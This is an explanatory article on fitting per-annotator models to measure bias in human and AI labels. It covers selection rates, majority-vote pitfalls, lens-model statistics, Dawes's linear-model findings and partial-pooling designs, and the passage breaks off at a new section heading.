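# Training one model per annotator to measure systematic bias in labels

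## What a model of one annotator is meant to measure

Developers often train and test machine learning systems on labels that people supply. For example, a crowd worker marks a comment as offensive or harmless, a radiologist marks a scan as normal or suspicious, or a rater scores a chatbot's answers. Records kept for other purposes also contain labels, such as each physician's treatment decisions in hospital records and each recruiter's choice of whom to interview in company records.

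Annotators have stable habits of judgment. For example, one rater objects to profanity more than another does, and one recruiter cares more about long experience. An analyst trains a per-annotator model on one person's past labels to predict how that person would label a new case, then studies the fitted model to learn about the person.

A more obvious way to find someone's habits is to give several people the same cases and compare their labels, but much of the available data does not allow this. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that most used several annotators per example but that 13 had only one at some stage. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), a survey of machine learning papers in social computing, covered 74 papers that collected their own human labels, and 34 of them did not state whether more than one person had labelled each item. *Pairwise Calibrated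 Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that some open datasets of people's preferences among AI answers have many annotators who each rate a different set of answers.

According to *Capturing Requirements for a Data Annotation Tool for Intensive Care* (2023), computing each clinician's bias could require several clinicians to label the same hospital admission, but their limited time is a reason to label each admission only once and cover as many as possible. Ordinary expert decisions usually don't offer a choice between one label and several, because one physician treats the patient and no colleague records what they would have done instead.

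### The basic terms

An *annotator* is anyone who assigns labels to cases, such as a schoolteacher who passes or fails essays. Suppose this teacher passes long essays more often than short ones of equal quality. That habit is a *tendency*, a stable way in which an annotator's labels depend on the features of cases, whether or not it is a mistake. *QuMATL* (Zhang, Lian and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in much the same sense, for a labelling pattern that comes from an annotator's background or preferences.

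*Noise* is variation in an annotator's labels that would not recur if the same person labelled the same case again. For example, a teacher might fail an essay late on Sunday but would have passed it on Monday morning. *Case difficulty* is a property of a case that makes annotators in general more likely to err or disagree on it, such as barely legible handwriting in an essay. *Gold-standard labels* are trusted answers for a set of cases, usually a small one. For example, three senior examiners might spend a day on forty essays and agree on a verdict for each.

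A *bias* is a tendency that departs from a stated standard. The teacher's preference for length is a bias if the examiners judge by the quality of the argument alone, but not if the school has decided that length shows effort and deserves credit. The teacher's own labels cannot determine which standard applies.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put several of these terms into one equation. They treat labelling as a measurement and write annotator i's underlying propensity to label case j correctly on occasion t as

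Y*ᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

where μⱼ stands for the true label of the case, βⱼ for its difficulty, ρᵢ for the annotator's stable tendency and σᵢⱼₜ for situational noise. In this equation ρᵢ is a single number per person. A per-annotator model replaces it with a function of the case's features. That matters for someone like the teacher, who may be lenient with long essays and strict with short ones and so look perfectly average overall.

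Their data also show that the measured differences between annotators depend heavily on what counts as an error. Four annotators judged, for 500 pairs of sentences, whether one sentence followed from the other, and two months later they reviewed their own and each other's answers. When Chew and colleagues counted departures from the consensus label as errors, annotators differed only modestly in how often they erred (a standard deviation of 0.30 on the log-odds scale, against 0.74 between items). When they counted a label as an error only if the annotator later rejected it, the standard deviation between annotators rose to 1.19 and that between items fell to 0.05. The reversal is large, but the exact figures deserve little weight because four annotators are too few to estimate a spread precisely.

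Noise can be large too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined the kind of data used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's ratings of their answers. In one dataset, PRISM, the median annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they had rated. In another, PluriHarms, the share was about a third. The prompts in each pair were not identical, so some of these differences may be reasonable, and the figures are probably best read as an upper limit on noise.

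### What selection rates leave out

The simplest check for bias against a group compares *selection rates*, the share of each group's cases that the annotator labels positive. It needs no trusted answers. Under a version of this check in US employment law, a selection rate below four-fifths of another group's creates a presumption of adverse impact.

Consider a reviewer who screens two groups of 1,000 job applicants, with 300 qualified people in each.

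| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 300 | 300 |
| Accepted | 300 | 300 |
| Accepted and qualified | 270 | 180 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 30% |
| True-positive rate | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The selection rates are identical, so the reviewer passes the four-fifths test. Yet a qualified applicant has a 90% chance of acceptance in group A and a 60% chance in group B. This difference of 0.30 is the *true-positive-rate gap*. In group B the reviewer rejected 120 qualified people and accepted 120 unqualified ones, so the mistakes did not change the total number accepted.

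The cancellation follows from what a selection rate is. If q is the qualified share of a group, then

selection rate = q × (true-positive rate) + (1 − q) × (false-positive rate)

where the false-positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom the reviewer accepts. For group A the two terms are 0.27 and 0.03, and for group B they are 0.18 and 0.12. Both sums are 0.30, and no one who sees only the sum can recover the parts.

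Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, made this objection to equal selection rates as a test of fairness and proposed equal true-positive rates as an alternative. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, had already pointed out that a decision maker could produce the pattern on purpose by choosing the wrong members of a group to prove a point about it. The pattern can also arise without malice. Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2024), in *Using Machine Bias to Measure Human Bias*, observe that reviewers who know less about one group will assess its members less accurately.

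Selection rates can also mislead in the opposite direction. If 300 people were qualified in group A and only 200 in group B, a reviewer who made no mistakes would accept 30% of group A and 20% of group B, and fail the four-fifths test. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives a hiring example in which 30% of the men and 40% of the women are qualified. Equal hiring rates in that example leave half of the qualified women without an offer.

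Dong and colleagues measured how far off the method can be by simulating ten reviewers at a time on four public datasets. The reviewers recognised about 95% of qualified men but only between 50% and 90% of qualified women, depending on the reviewer. The same share of men and women were qualified, which favours the use of selection rates. Even so, the difference in selection rates missed the true gap in recognition rates by 0.12 to 0.25 on average, when the true gaps ranged from about 0.05 to 0.45. Part of this error arises because the gap affects only qualified people, so it changes the overall selection rate by less. If 20% or 30% of people are qualified and the false-positive rates are equal, a true gap of 0.40 shifts the selection rate by only 0.08 or 0.12. An analyst who has only the selection rates cannot correct for this.

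### What agreement with the majority leaves out

When several people have labelled the same cases, analysts often treat the majority label as the truth and score each person against it. These scores are unreliable when annotators make the same mistakes.

Suppose five reviewers all make exactly the decisions in the table, and a sixth accepts only the 300 qualified applicants in each group. The majority label is then the label of the five, so each of them agrees with it on all 2,000 applicants and shows no gap between the groups. The accurate reviewer agrees with it on only 1,700. If the analyst treats the majority's acceptances as the truly positive cases, the accurate reviewer has a true-positive rate of 0.90 in group A and 0.60 in group B, so the analyst wrongly attributes the other five reviewers' gap of 0.30 to the accurate one.

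A majority vote may do little to narrow the gap between groups, even if the reviewers overlook different people. Suppose each of five reviewers misses any given qualified applicant with probability 0.1 in group A and 0.4 in group B, independently of the others. A majority vote then accepts 99% of the qualified applicants in group A and 68% in group B, a gap of 31 percentage points, compared with 30 for a single reviewer.

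In *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021) found that annotators from the same demographic group tended to have similar biases in several crowdsourced datasets. A panel drawn mostly from one group can therefore outvote everyone else on the cases where that group is biased. According to *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), members of the group targeted by a possibly offensive statement often disagree with the majority of its raters, and may know more about the context.

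Many annotators can disagree with the majority. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compared individual annotators with the majority vote on eight tasks. For the labelling of disgust, 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) below 0.3. A score this low could mean that the annotator was careless, misunderstood the task or saw something the others missed. A high score for the whole panel is not reassuring either, because a team can raise it by dropping the annotators who disagree, a practice that *The Consensus Trap* (2026) criticises.

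More sophisticated ways of pooling labels have the same weakness. In their simulations, Dong and colleagues also tried confident learning, a widely used method for finding label errors, on the combined labels of all ten reviewers plus a few gold-standard labels. The method assumes that errors are random among cases with the same true label. But every simulated reviewer was biased against the same group, and the resulting estimates of bias were off by 0.18 to 0.25 on average, no better than estimates from selection rates.

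### The procedure in four steps

Per-annotator modelling avoids pooling. The procedure is as follows:

1. Collect the labels that one person gave, with the features of each case.
2. Fit a model that predicts the label from the features.
3. Check that the model predicts the same person's labels on cases that played no part in the fitting.
4. Read the weights or rules that the model has learned, or test the model on chosen cases.

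Earlier psychologists who studied expert judgment did much the same with linear formulas. Dong and colleagues require every annotator's cases to come from the same population, as when a clinic assigns patients to physicians at random, but no two annotators need to have labelled the same case.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, applied the procedure to people and AI systems that judge whether a chatbot's text is safe. They described each text by the concepts it contains, such as ammunition, from a list of 483 for one dataset. For each annotator, they then fitted either a weighted sum of concepts or a set of rules that labels a text unsafe if any one rule is met. All the models for a dataset use the same concepts, so a difference between two models should reflect how the annotators weigh a text's content.

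On unseen texts, the models matched the labels of five AI annotators 71% to 83% of the time on one dataset and 74% to 80% on another. Accuracy in this range can be misleading. If an annotator calls 70% of texts safe, a model that always answers "safe" will match 70% of the labels without having learned anything. One rule-based model in the study matched its annotator, a small language model, on 73% of texts but caught only 47% of those the annotator had called unsafe.

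To check the models against known biases, the researchers instructed one AI annotator to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The fitted models differed in just those concepts. The researchers also edited texts to remove the features a model had relied on, then asked the annotator to label the new versions. This is a harder test than accuracy, because a model can predict labels well from a feature that only tends to occur alongside the one the annotator responds to. The models' predictions matched the annotators' labels on most of the edited texts, although some edits did little more than add a disclaimer.

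Oesterling and colleagues then studied 123 human raters, who had each labelled the same 350 conversations. They compared each rater's rules with those of a model fitted to experts' gold-standard labels. Some raters had marked conversations as unsafe because of what the user wrote, when the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected to replies that changed the subject instead of refusing. Both habits are biases relative to the experts' labels, but the researchers regard only the first as a failure to follow the task. They attribute the second to unclear instructions and think it has some merit.

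All of this describes the fitted model, which combines the annotator's tendencies with errors of its own. For example, a reviewer might accept 90% of qualified applicants in both group A and group B, but have made 900 recorded decisions on group A and only 100 on group B. A model fitted to those records may learn to recognize strong applications in group A but miss some in group B, so that it accepts 90% of qualified applicants in group A and 70% in group B. An analyst who scored the model against trusted answers would then report a gap of 0.20 that the reviewer does not have. Model error can also hide a real tendency. If a model of the schoolteacher has no access to essay length or anything correlated with it, the model cannot show a preference for long essays.

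Dong and colleagues therefore adjust each model before using it, so that the ratio of its positive predictions to the person's actual positive labels is the same in both groups. Even without that adjustment, an analyst can check the model's accuracy on unseen cases separately for each group. In the example, this check would show that the model predicts the reviewer's decisions less accurately in group B, so the apparent gap may come from the model.

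## Linear models of a single expert's judgments

Psychologists modelled individual experts long before developers collected labels for machine learning. Their method, *policy capturing*, regresses one expert's judgments on the information in each case. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) traces the idea to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, later Vice President of the United States, about what corn judges had in mind.

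Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, describes the standard procedure. The expert judges a set of cases that all come with the same list of numerical *cues*, the psychologists' word for features. The analyst then finds the weights that bring the sum

predicted judgment = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₖXₖ

as close as possible to the expert's actual judgments, measured by squared error.

Suppose the schoolteacher gives essays numerical marks, and the cues are the quality of the argument and the length. If all three are measured in standard deviations, a weight of 0.3 on length means that when two essays are equally well argued but one is a standard deviation longer, the teacher tends to mark the longer one 0.3 standard deviations higher. For pass/fail labels, analysts usually fit a logistic regression instead, in which the weighted sum predicts the log-odds of a pass.

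### Paramorphic models

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, warned against treating such a formula as an account of how the expert thinks. Formulas that look different can make identical predictions. Hoffman's example is X + Y and √(X² + Y² + 2XY), which are equal whenever X + Y is not negative. Judgments that fit one fit the other equally well, so collecting more judgments cannot show which calculation the expert performed, if either.

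A *paramorphic* model of an expert reproduces the expert's judgments but may have the wrong internal structure. Hoffman took the term from mineralogy, where calcite that forms from aragonite is called a *paramorph* of it. Both minerals are calcium carbonate, but their crystal structures differ.

One of Hoffman's cases shows that a model can fit an expert's judgments well without revealing much about how the expert made them. A psychologist judged people's sociability from eight personality scores and explained that some scores mattered only in pairs or only when they were extreme. Hoffman built a model to match this description, with products of scores and a transformation that discounted middling values. Its predictions correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's judgments, compared with 0.91 for a plain weighted sum of the eight scores.

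This does not prove that the psychologist was simply adding up scores. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) reports simulations in which weighted sums closely matched the results of many nonlinear rules, as long as each cue always affected the judgment in the same direction. Dawes concluded that linear models are poor models of human judgment because they fit too easily.

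An analyst can measure bias without knowing how the expert reasons. For example, testing whether a teacher gives longer essays higher marks at equal quality requires the relation between length and marks, but not the teacher's reasons for it. Those reasons matter more to someone who wants to change the habit or claim that the teacher intended it.

### The lens model equation

Fitted weights describe what an expert responds to. To find out how far those responses are mistaken, an analyst also needs the truth about each case, which psychologists call the *criterion*. In the *lens model* of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, the expert's judgment and the criterion are two separate functions of the same cues. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, write them as two regressions:

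Yₛ = Σ βₛ,ⱼXⱼ + εₛ (the expert's judgment)

Yₑ = Σ βₑ,ⱼXⱼ + εₑ (the criterion)

The ε terms are residuals, the part that each weighted sum fails to predict. The *lens model equation* then breaks down the expert's accuracy:

rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1−Rₑ²)·√(1−Rₛ²)

- rₐ is the expert's accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the criterion.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It equals 1 if the expert weights the cues in the same proportions as the regression for the criterion.
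- Rₑ is the correlation between the criterion and its predicted values. It measures how well a weighted sum of these cues can predict the truth.
- Rₛ is the correlation between the judgments and their predicted values, or how closely the expert keeps to a weighted sum.
- C is the correlation between the two sets of residuals. It is positive if the expert picks up something true that the weighted sums leave out, such as a telling combination of cues or a fact that is not on the list.

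The derivation expresses the judgments and the criterion in units of their standard deviations. Their predicted parts then have standard deviations Rₛ and Rₑ, so the covariance of those parts is G·Rₑ·Rₛ. The residuals have standard deviations √(1−Rₛ²) and √(1−Rₑ²), and their covariance is the second term. There are no other terms because least-squares residuals are uncorrelated with every weighted sum of the same cues.

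An expert with G = 0.9, Rₑ = 0.7, Rₛ = 0.8 and C = 0 has an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.50. If the fitted model makes the judgments instead, Rₛ becomes 1 because the model always follows its own weighted sum. The second term stays zero, so the model's accuracy is G·Rₑ = 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

The model outperforms the expert it imitates because it applies the same tendencies without the inconsistency. G is the same for both, so the model reproduces any mistake in how the expert weights the cues. This is a drawback for improving decisions, but it makes the model useful for measuring bias. If the teacher overvalues length, the model overvalues it on every essay.

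An expert can still be more accurate than the model if C is large enough. In the example, inconsistency lowers the expert's accuracy by 0.13 and the second term adds 0.43 × C, so C must be above about 0.29.

Rₛ falls below 1 when the expert is inconsistent, but also when the expert applies a nonlinear rule with perfect consistency or uses a cue that the model lacks. Asking the expert to judge the same cases twice helps to separate inconsistency from the other two causes. Hoffman did this with two people who judged intelligence from nine cues. The weighted sum accounted for practically all of the repeatable variance in one person's judgments but missed about 18% of it in the other's.

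The equation also leaves out overall severity, because shifting every mark by the same amount doesn't change a correlation. A teacher who marks every essay ten points too low has the same rₐ as one whose marks are identical except for that shift. The difference appears in the constant b₀, so an analyst of bias should examine b₀ as well as the weights.

### Evidence that models outperform their experts

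Goldberg tested the idea on a task that seemed to favour human judgment. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics on a scale from least to most psychotic. They saw only each patient's 11 scores on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a personality questionnaire. The criterion for accuracy was the patient's diagnosis as psychotic or neurotic. Clinicians believed that this distinction depended on patterns among the scores, which a weighted sum should handle badly.

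The typical clinician's judgments correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's predictions correlated 0.31. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the clinicians they modeled. Overfitting does not explain this, since the models were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons when Goldberg fitted them to a tenth of the profiles and tested both models and clinicians on the rest.

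The gain is small because the clinicians' departures from their own weighted sums were partly correct. Based on Goldberg's averages for the terms of the equation, these departures (Rₛ = 0.77) lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about 0.07, but the correct part (C = 0.08) restored nearly 0.05.

The average of all 29 clinicians' judgments correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a model of that average correlated 0.33, so modelling did not improve the panel's accuracy. Averaging had already cancelled much of the individual inconsistency that a model would otherwise remove.

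A 1971 study by Dawes is often cited alongside Goldberg's, although it modelled a panel rather than a single expert. The admissions committee of the University of Oregon's psychology department had rated applicants using a test score, undergraduate grades and the quality of the applicant's college. The committee's average rating correlated 0.19 with the ratings that faculty later gave the admitted students. The predictions of a linear model of the committee correlated 0.25 with those faculty ratings.

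This is weak evidence. The sample had 111 students, but because the committee's rating scale changed, the correlation of 0.19 comes from only 23 of them and has a standard error of about 0.2. The weights also describe the committee's average judgment, so if one member overvalued test scores and another undervalued them, the model could show neither tendency.

Karelaia and Hogarth collected lens model statistics for 259 tasks from 78 papers. The averages were:

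| | Mean |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the person (rₐ) | 0.55 |
| Accuracy of the model (G·Rₑ) | 0.64 |
| G | 0.81 |
| Rₑ | 0.79 |
| Rₛ | 0.80 |
| C | 0.05 |

The model's average advantage was 0.11 when the judges were novices and only 0.01 when they were experts. C averaged 0.17 in the 27 tasks with experts, against 0.03 for novices. A linear model of an expert annotator may therefore discard a fair amount of valid knowledge, some of it from cues the researchers never recorded.

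Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the models' accuracy from the equation and did not test the models on new cases, which probably overstates their accuracy. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), uses a somewhat different set of 249 tasks from 86 papers, so its averages may differ. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* says that earlier reviews did not properly correct for measurement error, which may have distorted their comparisons between kinds of task.

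The way an analyst codes the cues can also affect whether a model beats its expert. Dawes knew of one published exception to the models' success, a 1976 study by Robert Libby. In it, 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time on average and their models 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their own models. Goldberg then rescaled the ratios, many of which had very skewed distributions, and refitted the models to the same judgments. After the change, 72% of the models beat their officers.

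### Good predictions from the wrong weights

In 1972 Dawes retracted a 1971 explanation of why these models succeed, writing "I was wrong." The explanation had been that the expert follows valid principles unreliably and the model extracts those principles, much as the lens model equation suggests. Dawes had since asked a research assistant to build 10,000 models for each of several datasets, with weights of random size and only the direction of each cue fixed in advance. On average these models predicted the criterion about as well as the models of the experts, and sometimes much better. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published the full comparison in 1974. The table gives the correlations with the criterion, as Dawes later summarised them.

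| What people judged | Average judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, from MMPI profiles | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings (Oregon committee) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
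| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Equal weights did best in every row. So a model outperforming its expert is no evidence that its weights capture the expert's particular way of judging, since almost any weights with the right signs might have done as well.

The explanation is that different weighted sums of the same cues tend to agree with each other. As Dawes notes, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate 0.80 even if X and Y are unrelated. If the cues themselves have a correlation of ρ, the two sums correlate

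(4 + 5ρ) / (5 + 4ρ)

which is 0.96 for ρ = 0.7.

The same arithmetic applies when the target is the expert's judgments. Suppose good essays tend to be long, with a correlation of 0.7 between quality and length. One teacher gives length twice the weight of quality, and another does the reverse. Their marks will be almost the same on ordinary essays, although the first teacher is far more biased if only quality should count. A model with one teacher's weights would therefore predict the other's marks on unseen essays nearly as well as a model with the correct weights. This means that accuracy on unseen cases, the third step of the procedure, cannot confirm the interpretation of the weights in the fourth step.

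Correlated cues also make the estimated weights vary more from sample to sample. With two cues whose correlation is ρ, the standard error of each weight is 1/√(1−ρ²) times what it would be if the cues were uncorrelated. For ρ = 0.9 the factor is 2.3, so the analyst needs about five times as many labelled cases for the same precision. If the estimated weight on length is too high, the weight on quality will usually be too low, so the errors offset each other and the predictions barely change.

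According to Dawes, regression needs 15 to 20 cases per cue before its weights predict new cases better than equal weights do. Goldberg had 78 profiles per cue. With a long list of features, either ratio would require far more cases than many crowd workers have labelled, and interpreting individual weights takes more data than prediction does.

Hoffman gives an example in which a weight is seriously misleading. One cue correlates 0.40 with the judgments and a second does not correlate with them, but the two cues correlate 0.707 with each other. Regression gives the first cue a weight of 0.80 and the second a weight of −0.57. Hoffman notes that the second weight would be the same even if the judge had never seen that cue. In a large sample, an unseen cue could get this weight only if the judge was responding to something else related to it.

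Hoffman proposed multiplying each regression weight by the cue's correlation with the judgments and dividing by the squared multiple correlation. The first cue then gets a *relative weight* of 1 and the second gets 0. But this method can hide a bias. Suppose the first cue is an applicant's qualifications and the second is membership of a group whose members are better qualified on average. A reviewer who rewards qualifications and marks the group down could produce the same correlations. Members of the group would get the same average score as everyone else, and membership would have a relative weight of 0, even though the reviewer scores members lower than equally qualified non-members. The ordinary regression weight is more informative here, provided the analyst has good reason to think the reviewer knew who belonged to the group.

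### Designed cases with uncorrelated cues

An analyst who can choose the cases can remove the correlation between cues. If there are three cues, each high or low, the expert can judge several cases of each of the eight combinations, so that the cues vary independently. Hoffman shows that the variance of the predicted judgments is then the sum of the squared weights, so each cue has a definite share of that variance. Leaving one cue out of the regression also no longer changes the weights on the rest.

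Designed cases work best when the expert is available for new judgments, a few cues carry most of the information, and every combination of cue values is believable. Ten two-valued cues have 1,024 combinations. A well-chosen fraction of these is enough to estimate ten weights, but only if the effect of one cue does not depend on another. Designed cases also cannot fix problems in an archive of past decisions if the expert who made them has left. The resulting model is still paramorphic, meaning that it may predict the expert's judgments without describing how the expert reaches them.

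Using uncorrelated cues makes the cases less realistic. Brunswik argued for *representative design*, in which people judge cases that resemble the ones they normally meet. Outside the laboratory, cues overlap, so people can rely on one when another is missing or unclear. A set of cases with uncorrelated cues removes that overlap. It can also include unusual cases, such as a twenty-page essay without an argument. A teacher who has never seen such an essay may not mark it the way she marks ordinary ones.

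Much of the evidence on linear models comes from artificial cases like these. In Karelaia and Hogarth's collection, 62% of the laboratory tasks they could classify had uncorrelated cues, compared with none of the field tasks. Among tasks with highly correlated cues, people's accuracy averaged 0.61 in 18 field tasks and 0.36 in 7 laboratory tasks. The samples are small and the tasks differed in other ways, but the gap is a reason to doubt that laboratory results apply to field tasks.

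As a compromise, the analyst can search real records for unusual cases in which the correlated cues don't follow their usual pattern, such as long weak essays and short strong ones, and ask the expert to judge more of those. The analyst can also check whether weights from designed cases predict the expert's everyday labels. If they don't, the expert probably treats the designed cases differently. A successful prediction is less informative, because many other weights would have predicted the everyday labels too.

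## Fitting models when each annotator has labelled few cases

Crowd workers often label only a few dozen cases each. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) used toxicity ratings from 5,002 people, who had rated 22 online comments each on average. Models of text also usually have far more cues than the 11 MMPI scores that Goldberg's psychologists saw, because analysts usually get the features from an *encoder*, a pretrained neural network that turns each text into a list of numbers. BERT, a widely used encoder, produces 768 numbers per text. By Dawes's rule of 15 to 20 cases per cue, a regression on 768 features would need more than 11,000 labelled cases. To model someone who has labelled 22, the analyst has to use information from other annotators as well.

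### What the designs let annotators share

The table shows four common designs for yes-or-no labels. Each formula gives the log-odds that annotator j labels text x positive. Here e(x) is the list of numbers the encoder produces for x, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. A subscript j marks anything estimated separately for each annotator. The same designs work for images if an image encoder replaces the text encoder.

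| Design | Log-odds of a positive label | What annotators share |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | wⱼ·eⱼ(x) + bⱼ | Nothing |
| One output head each | wⱼ·e(x) + bⱼ | The encoder |
| Learned annotator vector | w·(e(x) + fⱼ) + b | The encoder and the weights |
| Random intercept | w·e(x) + b + ρⱼ | The encoder, the weights and a common distribution for ρⱼ |

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2022) compared two ways of predicting each annotator's labels. The first trains a separate model for each annotator, retraining the whole encoder, with more than 100 million parameters, on one person's labels. The second trains a single encoder on everyone's labels to learn which features of a post matter, and a small final layer for each annotator, the *head*, to learn how that person weighs them. The data included 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators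 had labelled for hate speech. The heads predicted individual labels somewhat better than the separate models, with an F1 score of 63.2 against 60.9. (F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that it finds.) The Gab annotators had labelled nearly 5,000 posts each on average, so sharing an encoder helped even with plentiful data.

Heads work badly for annotators who have labelled few cases. A head on top of BERT has 769 parameters, and 22 labels are too few to determine them. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2023) compares heads with a model trained on majority labels, which makes the same prediction for every annotator, and with the paper's own design, AART, which learns a vector for each annotator. The table gives the F1 scores, averaged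 over both labels and then over annotators.

| Dataset | Labels per annotator | Majority-label model | One head each | AART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 60 | 66.8 | 61.9 | 69.7 |
| Irony | 192 | 58.6 | 57.3 | 59.7 |
| Toxic tweets | 35 | 68.6 | 66.6 | 71.1 |

When Mokhberian and colleagues averaged scores over annotators, the heads did worse than the majority-label model on all three datasets. The heads did better when all the labels were pooled into one score, with 74.2 against 72.0 on the offensive tweets. Annotators who labelled many cases dominate a pooled score, so an analyst who wants to know whether the models work for most annotators should average over annotators.

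AART adds a vector for the annotator, fⱼ, to the vector that represents the text, then applies the same weights for every annotator. Training penalises long annotator vectors, so the vector of an annotator with few labels stays close to zero. An extra term in the training objective moves two annotators' vectors closer together when the annotators give the same text the same label, and further apart when they disagree.

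If the shared final layer is linear, the formula for this design expands to w·e(x) + b + w·fⱼ, and the last term does not depend on the text. All 768 numbers in the annotator's vector therefore amount to one fixed offset, which makes the annotator stricter or more lenient by the same amount on every text. Such a model cannot represent a schoolteacher who is lenient with long essays and strict with short ones. Capturing that kind of tendency requires either separate weights for each annotator or a network in which the vector interacts with the text.

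Gantt, Kane and White (2020), in *Natural Language Inference with Mixed Effects*, directly estimated the offsets of annotators who judged whether one sentence followed from another. Each annotator had a *random intercept*, an offset assumed to come from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and an unknown spread. The researchers also tried *random slopes*, which give each annotator a separate head, with the heads assumed to vary around a shared one.

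Gantt and colleagues found that random slopes did not reliably improve on random intercepts, and concluded that their annotators differed mainly in how they used the response scale rather than in how they interpreted the sentences. But each annotator had provided only 70 to 80 labels, which may be too few to reveal differences in weights. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) used far more data per person, from 23 trained annotators who had each labelled the moral values in about 5,000 tweets. The F1 score was 62.6 without information about the annotator, 66.8 with an offset for each annotator and 72.8 with a full set of weights for each. With that many labels, the weights improved the score more than the offsets did.

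A large language model can instead be given examples of a person's past labels in its prompt and asked for that person's label on a new text. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes several systems that did this in a 2025 competition on predicting annotators' labels. One system used ten examples per annotator, and another used as many as possible. This design assumes that the language model can infer someone's habits from the examples. It also gives the analyst no weights to read for each annotator, so the only way to study the model is to test it on chosen cases.

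### Partial pooling

*Partial pooling* means estimating each annotator's parameters partly from the other annotators' labels, which pulls estimates based on few labels toward the average. Random intercepts are the simplest example.

Suppose the schoolteacher gives numerical marks. Her raw offset r is the average difference between her n marks and the marks that the shared model predicts for the same essays. Her marks vary around her true offset with variance σ², and true offsets vary between teachers with variance τ². The pooled estimate is the value of ρ that minimises

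n(ρ − r)²/σ² + ρ²/τ²

The first term grows as the estimate moves away from the teacher's own marks, and the second grows as it moves away from the average teacher. Setting the derivative to zero gives

ρ = r × n/(n + k), where k = σ²/τ²

The ratio k is the number of labels at which the teacher's own marks and the average count equally. With k = 20 and a raw offset of 0.6, the pooled estimates are:

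| Labels | n/(n + 20) | Reported offset |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| 200 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

For pass/fail labels the formula is only approximate, but the pattern is the same.

When k is 20, a raw offset from ten labels has a sampling variance of σ²/10, or 2τ², which is twice the real variance between teachers. A ranking by raw offsets would therefore put many teachers with few labels at the top and bottom by chance. Shrinking the offsets reduces their average squared error from 2τ² to 0.67τ².

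But an auditor is usually looking for unusual annotators. If two teachers both have a raw offset of 0.6, but one has marked 10 essays and the other 200, their reported offsets are 0.20 and 0.55. An auditor who investigates everyone with a reported offset above 0.5 would miss the first teacher. The panel also looks more uniform than it is. Among teachers with ten labels each, the standard deviation of the reported offsets is only 58% of the standard deviation of the true offsets.

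Shrinkage can be worse for estimates of bias against a group than for estimates of overall leniency. Suppose a reviewer has made 200 decisions, but only ten on applicants from group B. The estimate of the reviewer's overall leniency barely shrinks, while the estimate of how the reviewer treats group B shrinks by about two-thirds because it is based on only those ten decisions.

Partial pooling also pulls estimates toward the panel's average, which may be biased. Suppose the average reviewer has a true-positive-rate gap of 0.30, and a new reviewer's few decisions show no gap. If those decisions carry the weight of ten labels and k is again 20, the pooled estimate for the new reviewer is 0.30 × 20/30 = 0.20. The new reviewer is assigned two-thirds of the average gap despite showing none. Majority labels caused a similar problem, where an accurate reviewer looked biased because the other five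 were.

An audit should report the raw estimate and the number of labels next to each pooled estimate. If an annotator has labelled few cases, a pooled estimate near the average mainly reflects the lack of evidence about that person and does not show that they are typical.

Neural designs shrink estimates too, but without an explicit k. In AART, the amount of shrinkage depends on the penalty on long vectors and on when training stops. An analyst can measure it by adding simulated annotators with known tendencies and few labels, then checking how much of each tendency the model recovers. Mokhberian and colleagues did something similar with 16 artificial annotators, half of whom always gave the majority label and half never did. The model learned clearly different vectors for the two groups. Because both groups were extreme, this result does not establish how well the method would recover a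 moderate tendency.

### Pooling by demographic group

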